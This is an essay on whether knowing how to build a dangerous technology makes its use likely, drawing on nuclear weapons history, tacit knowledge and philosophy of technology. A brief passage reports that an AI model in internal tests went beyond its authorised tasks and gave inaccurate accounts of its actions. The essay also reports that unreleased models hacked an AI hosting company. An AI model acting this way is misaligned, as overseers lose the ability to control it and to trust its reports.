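# Knowing how to build a dangerous technology and using it: does the first make the second likely?

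## The steps between knowing and using

Knowing how to build a dangerous technology, building it and using it are separate steps. People who write about nuclear weapons, and more recently about artificial intelligence, disagree over whether the knowledge makes the use likely. The discovery behind the atomic bomb came in December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy, among the products. The American Physical Society's *December 1938* recounts how the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two. On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a uranium bomb.

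That is a gap of less than seven years, according to Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020). The anniversary of the bombing prompted the article, but its title calls only the bomb inevitable. A bomb can be stored for decades without anyone dropping it, so even a good argument that physics made the bomb inevitable would not explain why one was dropped on Hiroshima.

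### From theory to use

Several steps lie between an idea in physics and a ruined city. The same steps apply, with some strain, to an AI model.

| Step | Meaning | Atomic bomb | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical knowledge | Facts and principles that show a technology is possible | The physics of fission | A published training method |
| Know-how | The practical ability to design and make the thing, including skills no document contains | Separating isotopes, designing a working device | The engineering skill to carry out a large training run |
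| Capability | Know-how together with the materials, equipment, people and organisation needed to build | Uranium, separation plants, a workforce | Chips, data, electricity, staff |
| Possession | Having a finished device or trained system, whether or not anyone ever uses it | A warhead in storage | The trained weights |
| Deployment | Making the finished technology ready or available for use | A warhead on a missile | Release to users |
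| Use | Exercising the dangerous power itself | Detonation in war | Running the system to cause harm |

Theory spreads quickly. Hahn and Strassmann published on 6 January 1939. By 25 January the physicist Leo Szilard was writing to the financier Lewis Strauss about the news, in a letter quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*. By the next day, laboratories in New York and Paris had confirmed fission, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in England, told the British government that a "super-bomb" was possible. It would need pure uranium-235, the light form of the metal, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. They pointed out in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that all the theoretical data were already in print, which was why they feared that Germany might be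 building the same weapon.

Frisch and Peierls had much less of the know-how. They put the critical size, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that will explode, at about a pound. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis fundamentally sound but their estimate of the critical size far too low. Nobody had yet applied the new methods of isotope separation to uranium, and they admitted that they lacked the experience with large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably. Some of what they were missing was tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold as skill and pass on through practice.

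*Knowledge vs Technology*, a short post on an internet forum, uses a fusion reactor to explore whether knowing completely how to build something amounts to having it. It compares a world in which people know how to build a commercially feasible reactor but have not built one with a world in which one is running. If *u* is the total uncertainty in the plans, shouldn't the gap between the two worlds shrink to zero as *u* does?

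When *u* reaches zero, there is no longer a risk that the reactor will fail to work once somebody builds it, but building it still takes materials, money, years of labour and a decision to go ahead. The post concedes in a later note that a reactor is more useful than the knowledge of how to make one. There is also reason to doubt that *u* reaches zero on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a blueprint as containing every detail needed for manufacture, but adds that engineers still need manufactured copies to test, and often revise the design afterwards. Frisch and Peierls, for example, wrote that they could settle the critical size only once someone had separated a small amount of uranium. The steps therefore overlap, because people acquire part of their know-how by starting to build.

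Many who know the theory behind a dangerous technology never become able to build it. According to the American Institute of Physics chronology, Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, still had only a small fission programme in 1943 because it lacked resources. Other states have come most of the way to a bomb. They have what writers on nuclear weapons call nuclear latency, the ability to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235) or to separate plutonium, the other bomb material, which would let them build a bomb if they chose to.

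A state can possess nuclear weapons for a long time without deploying any, and deployed weapons vary in how ready they are for use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About a third of these, 4,012, were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026) counts a total of 320 warheads held by Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, none of them deployed.

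Possessing an AI model means having its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had trained a model named GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model went beyond the tasks it had authority for and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. OpenAI held it back and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Deployment comes in degrees here too. According to the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI opened that earlier model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and promised it to paying subscribers over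 the following days.

The parallel with warheads weakens here because a company can use a model without releasing it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Unreleased models also carried out the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unlike a warhead in storage, an unreleased model may be running all day, in effect deployed to its maker's own staff, and it can do damage outside the company.

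The Hugging Face case also fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "use", in which someone deliberately uses a weapon at a particular time. Bloomberg describes the industry's recent security incidents as test versions of models getting into outside platforms, which could happen without anyone intending harm. When people do intend harm, an AI model may supply only part of the attack. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert assessment, notes that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, mostly to scale up the preparatory stages. That is harmful use, but it is far less severe than the worst use people think such systems are capable of, so a claim that "AI will be used to cause harm" needs to specify how much harm.

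### What "it will be applied" can mean

"Application" can mean building, deployment or use, and the word alone doesn't show which one a speaker means. A power station, a warhead in a bunker and the destruction of Hiroshima are all applications of fission. The technological imperative is the claim that what can be made or done with technology will be, or must be, made or done. The claim is imprecise because it combines building with use ("made or done") and a forecast with a demand ("will be, or must be").

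Someone who predicts that dangerous knowledge will be applied may be claiming that people who know how to build a technology will build it, or that people who build it will use it. Frisch and Peierls treated these as separate questions in 1940. They urged Britain to start producing an atomic bomb quickly, even if it had no intention of attacking anyone with it, because they thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. They also warned that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might find it unsuitable as a weapon.

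Some made-up numbers show what hangs on the distinction. Suppose that a country has the know-how for a new weapon. The chance that it builds the weapon is 30%. If it builds, the chance that it goes on to use the weapon is 10%. The chance that it does both is the product:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3%.

Proving that either step is certain would not make use more likely than not. If the country were certain to build the weapon, the 30% would become 100%, and the chance of use would rise to 10%. If it were instead certain to use the weapon once it had it, the 10% would become 100%, but the chance of use would still be only 30%, because the country would probably never have the weapon. A speaker who says that the know-how has "a 30% chance of being applied", and lets the audience imagine an attack on a city, overstates the danger tenfold, since the original estimates put the chance of use at 3%.

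The 10% is the chance of use in cases where the country did build the weapon, and those cases may not be typical. A government that builds because it is already at war may be far more willing to use the weapon than the same government in peacetime. Anyone who estimates the chances of building and of use separately, from different kinds of evidence, and then multiplies them can miss this.

The best-known general claim in this area is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will be obtained. A capability here is a power that a technology gives people, so obtaining one takes more than being able to build the technology. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability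 does not imply "even that it will be used at all", so anyone who cites the conjecture as a reason to expect catastrophe needs a separate argument that the capability will be used.

### This holder, or someone at some time

"It will be used" can mean that a particular holder, such as a government or company, will use the technology, or that someone will use it at some time. Evidence can support one of these claims and count against the other. Suppose 100 holders of a weapon each have a 1% chance of ever using it. Any given holder will almost certainly never use it, but if their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them will is about 63%. If they all hold back for the same reason and would all give way together, that chance could be as low as 1%.

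An annual risk too small to worry about may also add up to a large one over a century. The annual risk of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A claim that someone will use the technology at some time also covers the least typical holders of the knowledge. In later work, Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. We can learn little about these actors from evidence that most governments are cautious.

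The completion conjecture is about whether someone eventually builds a technology, so it can be true even if most countries and companies never do. The user also doesn't have to be the builder. A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need the know-how to train it and avoids most of the expense. A developer can also release the weights to everyone. When OpenAI delayed an earlier model whose weights it planned to publish, its chief executive Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Use depends mostly on one company's decisions until it publishes the weights, after which anyone with enough computing power can use the model for as long as copies exist.

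### Theory early and late

The steps do not always happen in order, and theory can come decades before practice. Einstein stated the equivalence of mass and energy in 1905, forty years before the first bomb, though his equation gave no hint of how to get the energy out. Szilard imagined a nuclear bomb in 1934, when most scientists doubted that anyone could extract usable energy from the nucleus. The length of the gap between theory and know-how depends on what counts as the theory of the bomb, and the gap was short if measured from the discovery of fission.

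Theory can also come after practice. In that same year, 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without noticing. From 1935 to 1937, Hahn, Meitner and Strassmann studied the products of such experiments and mistook them for new elements heavier than uranium. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) calls fission "totally unexpected", unlike the neutrino and the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted long before anyone found them. For more than four years, people could split uranium nuclei, a few at a time, without knowing they were doing it. AI developers are routinely in a similar position. For example, OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it learned from tests how far the model would stray from its instructions.

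## What counts as knowing how to build a dangerous technology

Someone who steals a complete set of plans for a weapon may still not know how to build it, because part of that knowledge may be skill, which could take years of work to develop. If know-how consists only of facts, good enough plans would give it to any reader, and secrecy would be the main defence.

### Facts and skill

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued, most fully in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. Someone can learn every rule and maxim of chess and still play badly, or tell witty jokes without knowing what rules they follow. Ryle argued that know-how can't simply be knowledge of the right rules, because that would lead to an infinite regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always means first thinking of the right instruction and then following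 it. Thinking of the right instruction is itself something people do well or badly, so to do it well, a person would first have to think of another instruction about which instruction to think of. The same would be true of that instruction, and so on without end, so nobody could ever act intelligently.

The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their account, if a woman knows how to ride a bicycle, there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. They argue this partly from grammar. "She knows how to ride" looks like "she knows where to find a newspaper", which describes knowing a fact. They answer the regress by pointing out that people constantly act on what they know without first calling it to mind, as when someone turns a doorknob.

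Stanley and Williamson add that to have know-how, a person must know the relevant fact in a practical way, which they call a practical mode of presentation. A beginner who watches a skilled cyclist and thinks "that is a way for me to ride" knows the right fact but will still fall off, because she doesn't yet know it in that way. Critics suspect that the phrase is just another name for skill. The thief with the plans may be unable to build anything on both Ryle's view and theirs. Ryle would say that he lacks a skill, and Stanley and Williamson could say that he has read the facts without grasping them in the practical way.

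Stanley and Williamson also separate know-how from ability. They argue that a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play, though she can no longer do it. Similarly, a bomb designer without uranium knows how to build a bomb but cannot build one.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, based his view of knowledge on the practice of research. His slogan was that "we can know more than we can tell", according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal. Polanyi had a political motive. He feared state planning of science, and thought a state should not direct scientific skill if that skill was too personal for the state to possess. His idea about skill has held up better than his use of it to argue against planning. In the 1930s many physicists wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and E. O.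 Lawrence's group in Berkeley had published many papers on how theirs worked. Dennis writes that builders elsewhere often failed unless they could recruit one of Lawrence's students.

### The fusion reactor again

The forum post *Knowledge vs Technology* suggested that the gap between having plans for a fusion reactor and having the reactor should close as the uncertainty in the plans goes to zero.

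Putting a price on the reactor shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that a working reactor is worth £10 billion, that building one costs £4 billion, and that *u* is the chance that the plans fail. People who have only the plans, and who decide to build, can expect a return of (1 − *u*) × 10 − 4. People who already have the reactor have 10. The gap between them, in billions, is:

10 − [(1 − *u*) × 10 − 4] = 10*u* + 4.

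The gap is £9 billion when *u* is 0.5 and £5 billion when *u* is 0.1. The post correctly states that the first term disappears with perfect plans, but it leaves out the second term, the whole cost of construction, which keeps the gap at £4 billion.

The author later concedes that the reactor is more useful, which, according to the same note, settles the puzzle if utility is the measure of technological level. For a dangerous technology, this gives up nearly all of the claim that perfect plans and a reactor are equivalent, because people fear a bomb for what it can do, and plans can't flatten a city. Someone who defines "technology" as knowledge can still treat the two as equivalent, but nothing about danger follows from that definition.

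The argument holds for some technologies, because the difficulty of building from instructions varies enormously. When building takes almost no effort or materials, as in copying a computer file, having perfect instructions is close to having the technology, but this is not true of a reactor or a bomb.

Another problem is that the post's *u* covers only uncertainties in models, simulations and calculations, all of which concern the design. A team could have no doubts about a design and still have nobody who can weld it together. Soviet physicists were in roughly this position in 1945, when they had a detailed description of a bomb they knew had worked.

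### Copying a bomb that worked

The description came from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory in New Mexico. He passed it to Soviet intelligence in June 1945, a few weeks before the United States tested the bomb and then dropped one of the same design on Nagasaki. The Soviet designers had begun work on a bomb of their own but decided a copy would be safer. Stalin gave the project the highest priority. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken to make the original.

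The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*), use this history to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, named 70 people he wanted for the first design centre, an official asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. Khariton later said that the information from Fuchs had not much reduced the experimental work, and that his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Most of their trouble was with engineering, and in 1948 the project brought in a general who was an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of it.

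Britain had an advantage over the Soviet Union because more than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos. When the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, the mission's members wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs helped a great deal, and his memory was outstanding because he had been preparing reports for Moscow. The British hoped to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". In late 1944 they had planned an atomic energy research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The bomb took five years. By the time Britain tested it in 1952, it was no longer a copy, because the team had changed the design twice, the first time over safety concerns.

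The four years and the five years don't show how much of this delay was due to missing tacit knowledge. Both countries also had to produce the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, and the Soviet Union had to create an entire industry to do so just after a ruinous war. British departments with other priorities were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can say how long the design work would have taken if the material had been there from the start.

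The case of a second American laboratory, founded at Livermore, California, in 1952, comes closer to isolating the effect of tacit knowledge. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, and the country already had the fissile material. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, still failed, and the first left the test tower standing. Dennis attributes the failures partly to missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs instead of following Los Alamos, and new designs can fail even when experienced people build them.

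Other parts of the record count against the view that the skill is local and hard to recreate. Every country that had followed the United States in testing a bomb by the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit is awkward for this view. They also found that three of the four countries that went on from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had. Skill may therefore matter most for the first bomb. Pakistan's history fits this. American officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

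### What the designers know

The physicists who began the Manhattan Project did not expect this difficulty. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought building a bomb would be easy once the plutonium existed. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory included 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

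By the time MacKenzie and Spinardi did their research, weapon designers had half a century of experience and the world's fastest computers. The two interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified questions about how designers work rather than what any particular weapon contains. The computer programs used to design American weapons have between 100,000 and a million lines of code and are based on well-established physics, yet one designer said that "you certainly can't do the calculations from first principles". Another estimated that the programs account for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why, and designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured force of the explosion came within 25% of it.

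They said that judgement filled the gap. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and another counted about seventy. Designers learned from older colleagues, who reviewed their proposals so harshly that one designer had seen men in tears. A designer who tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook gave up because it was "too dynamic". Judgement also mattered in the factories, where parts picked up small nicks and scratches. For each type of weapon, Livermore designers had to decide whether such damage mattered in some 150 to 200 cases a month.

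These witnesses had an interest in saying that only nuclear tests could train their judgement, because governments were considering a test ban that could threaten their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists did not claim that their programs were enough, though they might have liked to. That is a fair answer to the suspicion of bias, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons that leave little margin for error. A country that wanted only a crude bomb would need less of their judgement, though it is hard to tell from their evidence how much less.

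### Three physicists and a library

Livermore had tested something like that question. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington, published newly declassified papers on it.

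The three had computer time and the open literature, which had grown much since 1945. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime physicists had not. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow might give something away. The managers were in effect guarding against a leak of tacit knowledge. After about three man-years of work, the physicists had a complete design, which they thought credible without a test. They had chosen the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because they found the problem more appealing.

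Whether the design would have worked is uncertain, because the government has blacked out most of the report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points to the uncensored parts of a critique by two Livermore reviewers. Calculations with the laboratory's own programs disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Dobson, however, recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior designer, had told the physicists that their design would have made an impressive bang, of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence of success and that people should stop citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design.

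The later releases weaken that conclusion a little. In his introduction to briefings on the experiment, Frank treated its success as a fact he could state openly, and a State Department notice called the design "workable", according to the National Security Archive. Neither document shows what counted as success, and the notice announced a briefing its readers had not yet attended. It seems reasonable to think that the physicists' design had a fair chance of exploding, and that nobody outside the laboratory knows how good a chance.

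In any case, they only designed a bomb. In the exercise, the imaginary country already had factories, workshops and a supply of plutonium. An appendix gives $60 million as a typical price for the plutonium facilities, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. The exercise therefore left out most of the work that had held up the British and Soviet programmes, so it does not contradict what MacKenzie and Spinardi say about them. Wellerstein points out that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than making the material and assembling the device without killing yourself.

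The experimenters also brought knowledge they could not have read in a library. When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory had selected these three strictly, and they ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A doctorate is itself a long apprenticeship. Public documents helped people with that training a great deal, but the experiment did not test how much they would help people without it.

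### Losing the skill

If a skill exists only in the people who practice it, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped for perhaps two generations, and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Textbooks and diagrams would survive, but a country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it slows the work down. With inspections and good intelligence, other countries might then detect the effort in time.

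Mackenzie and Spinardi set three limits on the claim. People would still know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage and guide efforts to build one. Some of the skill would survive elsewhere, for instance in civil nuclear power. And every known programme has been large and elaborate, so nobody knows how far a small group willing to take short cuts would get. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say that nothing in their research rules out somebody putting together a crude device "reasonably quickly". The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor had argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the fissile material could build a bomb with ordinary equipment. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, according to which a terrorist group would need people experienced in several specialities and would still run into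 substantial problems.

I find it hard to see how "uninvented" survives that third limit, at least if the word suggests safety.

A country that had forgotten how to make compact missile warheads might still manage to build a crude bomb, which can destroy a city. The claim that weapons knowledge can be lost is stronger for refined arsenals, where the loss can begin even if nobody disarms. The nuclear powers stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Some senior American designers left, and those who remained increasingly trusted their computer programs. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

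The United States later lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. Los Alamos later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity that the original workers never knew they needed, and that modern methods had removed it.

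This loss is stranger than the one MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, because the original workers didn't know about the impurity and so could not have taught their successors about it. They knew how to make Fogbank only in the sense that their process worked, and it worked only as long as their suppliers and methods stayed the same. But the United States did recover the process, using money, imperfect records and old samples for comparison. Fogbank is therefore good evidence that a lapse in practice causes delay, but not that it causes permanent loss.

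Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, alongside dismantling its materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people. Dennis similarly concludes that a secret programme without this knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it.

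### Machines and AI in place of skill

Skills can also become unnecessary. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Dennis points out that a laboratory now buys a machine and trains people to use it. Sociologists call this transfer of skill from people to equipment black-boxing.

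Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq tried to make up for its lack of skill by spending money. It had computers, a thorough collection of the published literature and much specialised Western equipment. The equipment saved some of the work, but Iraq still had to learn how to use it. After more than a decade it had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the reactor that might have supplied Iraq's plutonium.

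Whether an AI model could supply what Iraq was missing may depend on an ambiguity in how tacit knowledge is defined. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A model might work out a skill that nobody has written down yet, or piece it together from scattered hints, but a model that produces only text can't directly pass on a skill that can't be written down. Unlike a manual, though, it can suggest what to try next when a beginner describes what went wrong or sends a photograph of it, which is a good part of what an apprentice gets from a master.

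*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a set of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, too few for the comparison to show much in either direction. Pooling results from the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

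The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It can't rule out a useful gain on single tasks, and it did not test how much the models help people who already have some training, such as the Livermore physicists. No comparable randomised trial with models from 2026 appears to be public as of October 2026, so there is no evidence of this kind on how much of the missing skill current models supply.

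## Having a power and exercising it

People often don't do things that they have all the skill and equipment to do. Aristotle explains how this is possible in the ninth book (Theta) of his *Metaphysics*. He separates capacities that involve reason, such as medicine, from those that don't, such as the heat of a fire, which can only make things hot. A capacity that involves reason can produce opposite results. A doctor can make people ill as well as heal them, because anyone who understands health also understands its absence (chapter 2).

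In chapter 5, Aristotle argues that a skill alone doesn't determine how it is used. When fire meets dry wood and nothing is in the way, the wood has to burn. If medical skill worked like that, a doctor who met a patient would have to cure him and poison him at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that desire or choice settles which she does. On this view, know-how alone never explains use. To explain why a doctor poisoned a patient, we would also need to know why she wanted or chose to.

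But Aristotle also thinks that once someone with a power decisively wants one of its possible outcomes, and is in circumstances where she can bring it about, she must act. So only desire and opportunity separate the power from its exercise, and both can change quickly. His account also covers only deliberate use. A finished bomb is more like the fire than the doctor, because a fault that sets off its detonators in the right way will make it explode whatever anyone wants.

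### Speaking and breathing

The Megarians, opponents of Aristotle, held that nobody has a power except while exercising it. Aristotle replied that a builder doesn't lose his craft each time he puts down his tools. Hans Jonas, a German-Jewish philosopher, agreed with Aristotle about individuals but not about modern societies. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that the technology of the previous half-century had changed the basis of ethics. In *Technology as a Subject for Ethics* (1982), he gave five reasons for this, one of which was that societies cannot leave their technical powers unused.

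Hans Jonas distinguished powers like speech, which a person can have without using, from powers like breathing, which a person has to use. *Etika techniky podle Hanse Jonase*, by Šimek, explains that Jonas thought technology had come to resemble breathing in any society that has staked its existence on constantly using what it can do. The more technology such a society needs to keep running, the less difference there is between what it can do and what it must do.

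Jonas explained in other essays how a society gets into this position. Before the machines of the late eighteenth century, people had a fairly fixed stock of tools for fairly fixed purposes, and the great classical cultures soon had about as much technology as they wanted. Modern technology also creates new purposes. People learn that something they had never thought of wanting is feasible, start to want it, and after a while can't manage without it. Economic competition and the desire for power and security have a similar effect. By now technology supports so many people that they could not return to an earlier way of life, and when it harms them they have to look for a technical remedy.

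Jonas also thought that the method of modern science encourages application. In his view, a scientist who does an experiment already changes nature on a small scale to see how it works, and the results prompt large-scale applications, which raise new questions for science. This is the weakest step in his argument. Lopes (2025) notes in *A filosofia da tecnologia em Hans Jonas* that Jonas himself thought the new physics of the seventeenth century had little or no influence on invention until the industrial revolution. Scientists therefore worked in the modern way for well over a century without much practical result. Nuclear testing is also hard to reconcile with this step, since states have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions as tests, which are experiments on an enormous scale, and only two in war.

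The argument from dependence is stronger, at least for powers in constant economic use. Around half the people alive eat food grown with nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make from air and, usually, natural gas. A country that feeds itself this way can't stop using the power without its people going hungry.

Nuclear reactors are a harder case for Jonas. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from them in 2010 and closed the last three in April 2023. A defender of Jonas could reply that Germany only switched to other technologies, and that Jonas was writing about a society's technical powers as a whole, which is how Šimek reports the claim. But that makes the claim much less alarming, because a society may be bound to use its technical powers in general and still be free to give up any particular one for which it has a substitute.

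A stored nuclear weapon has little in common with breathing, because nobody needs nuclear explosions for daily life. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The organisations that look after the warheads do need constant activity, however. Šimek corrects Jonas's example by pointing out that a child has to speak in order to learn to speak. Weapon designers likewise lose their skill if they don't practise. But they practise by designing and testing, so their need for practice is a reason to expect more building but not to expect more use in war.

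Governments also rely on nuclear weapons every day to deter attack, which could be called constant use. This makes them dependent on possessing and deploying the weapons, but not on detonating them. If a government detonated one in reply to an attack, deterrence would already have failed.

Jonas largely agreed about bombs. He thought it too simple to say that people should leave the bomb alone and use the reactor, but he was objecting to the reactor, whose waste would burden people for tens of thousands of years. According to Lopes, he held that a sane fear could prevent a sudden nuclear holocaust with relative ease, and he worried more about the cumulative effect of using peaceful technology every day. He is therefore a poor authority for the prediction that somebody will use a stored weapon. He may have been too confident, though, since a sane fear helps only if everyone who controls such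 a weapon feels it.

Two German critics challenged the idea of a compulsion that nobody controls. Hans Lenk asked in 1987 whether Jonas was demonising technology by treating it as a process with its own laws. Micha Werner objected in 2003 that no collective agent called "humanity" exists to use technology or suffer from it. There are only many different people, some of whom use technology far more than others and some of whom suffer far more from it.

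Werner's point matters for predicting use, because "society cannot keep this power idle" leaves open who would decide to use it. Jonas's own answer to that question changed. In his 1979 book he wrote of a collective author of the deed. In a 1981 interview he put more weight on individual people, and in 1990 he named national and multinational institutions and companies as the main drivers, though he added that they too seemed subject to the process. The 1990 version is the easiest to test, because researchers can look at what particular companies and governments do under pressure.

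Lopes denies that Jonas was a strong determinist, someone who thinks that past conditions and the laws of nature leave technology only one possible course. Jonas's practical proposals support this reading. In 1987 he suggested constitutional rules that would use special legislation, long moratoria and qualified majorities to take especially harmful and perhaps irreversible innovations out of the market's control. A moratorium on a power would be pointless if society was bound to use it. Jonas did doubt that voters would give up present comforts for later generations, and in 1979 he was willing to consider whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might do better. Karl Popper accused him of betraying the open society. Even so, the idea shows that Jonas thought restraint was politically difficult but possible.

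Part of his argument survives, but only conditionally. People find it harder to leave a power unused the more they depend on its daily use and the fewer substitutes they have.

### Can, will and ought

Jonas's argument is one of a family of claims called the technological imperative. The systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan used another as the title of a late-1960s essay, *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. Philosophers usually hold the reverse, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan complained that planners had come to treat being able to do something as a reason for doing it.

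The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954) that technical choices had become automatic. In his view, an engineer who measures two methods and finds one more efficient has nothing left to choose. Ellul quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle in the later English edition. Soustelle had said of the atomic bomb in 1960, the year of the first French test, that because it was possible, it was necessary. Ellul thought this was a fitting motto for technical development in general.

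At his security clearance hearing in 1954, Robert Oppenheimer said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. He didn't think anybody had opposed making it, though there had been some debate about what to do with it once it was made.

The technological imperative can be a prediction that somebody will do whatever people can do with technology, a claim that people do technical things partly because they can, or a claim that they ought to do whatever technology makes possible. Šimek gives a weaker moral version, that people are permitted to do whatever technology lets them do.

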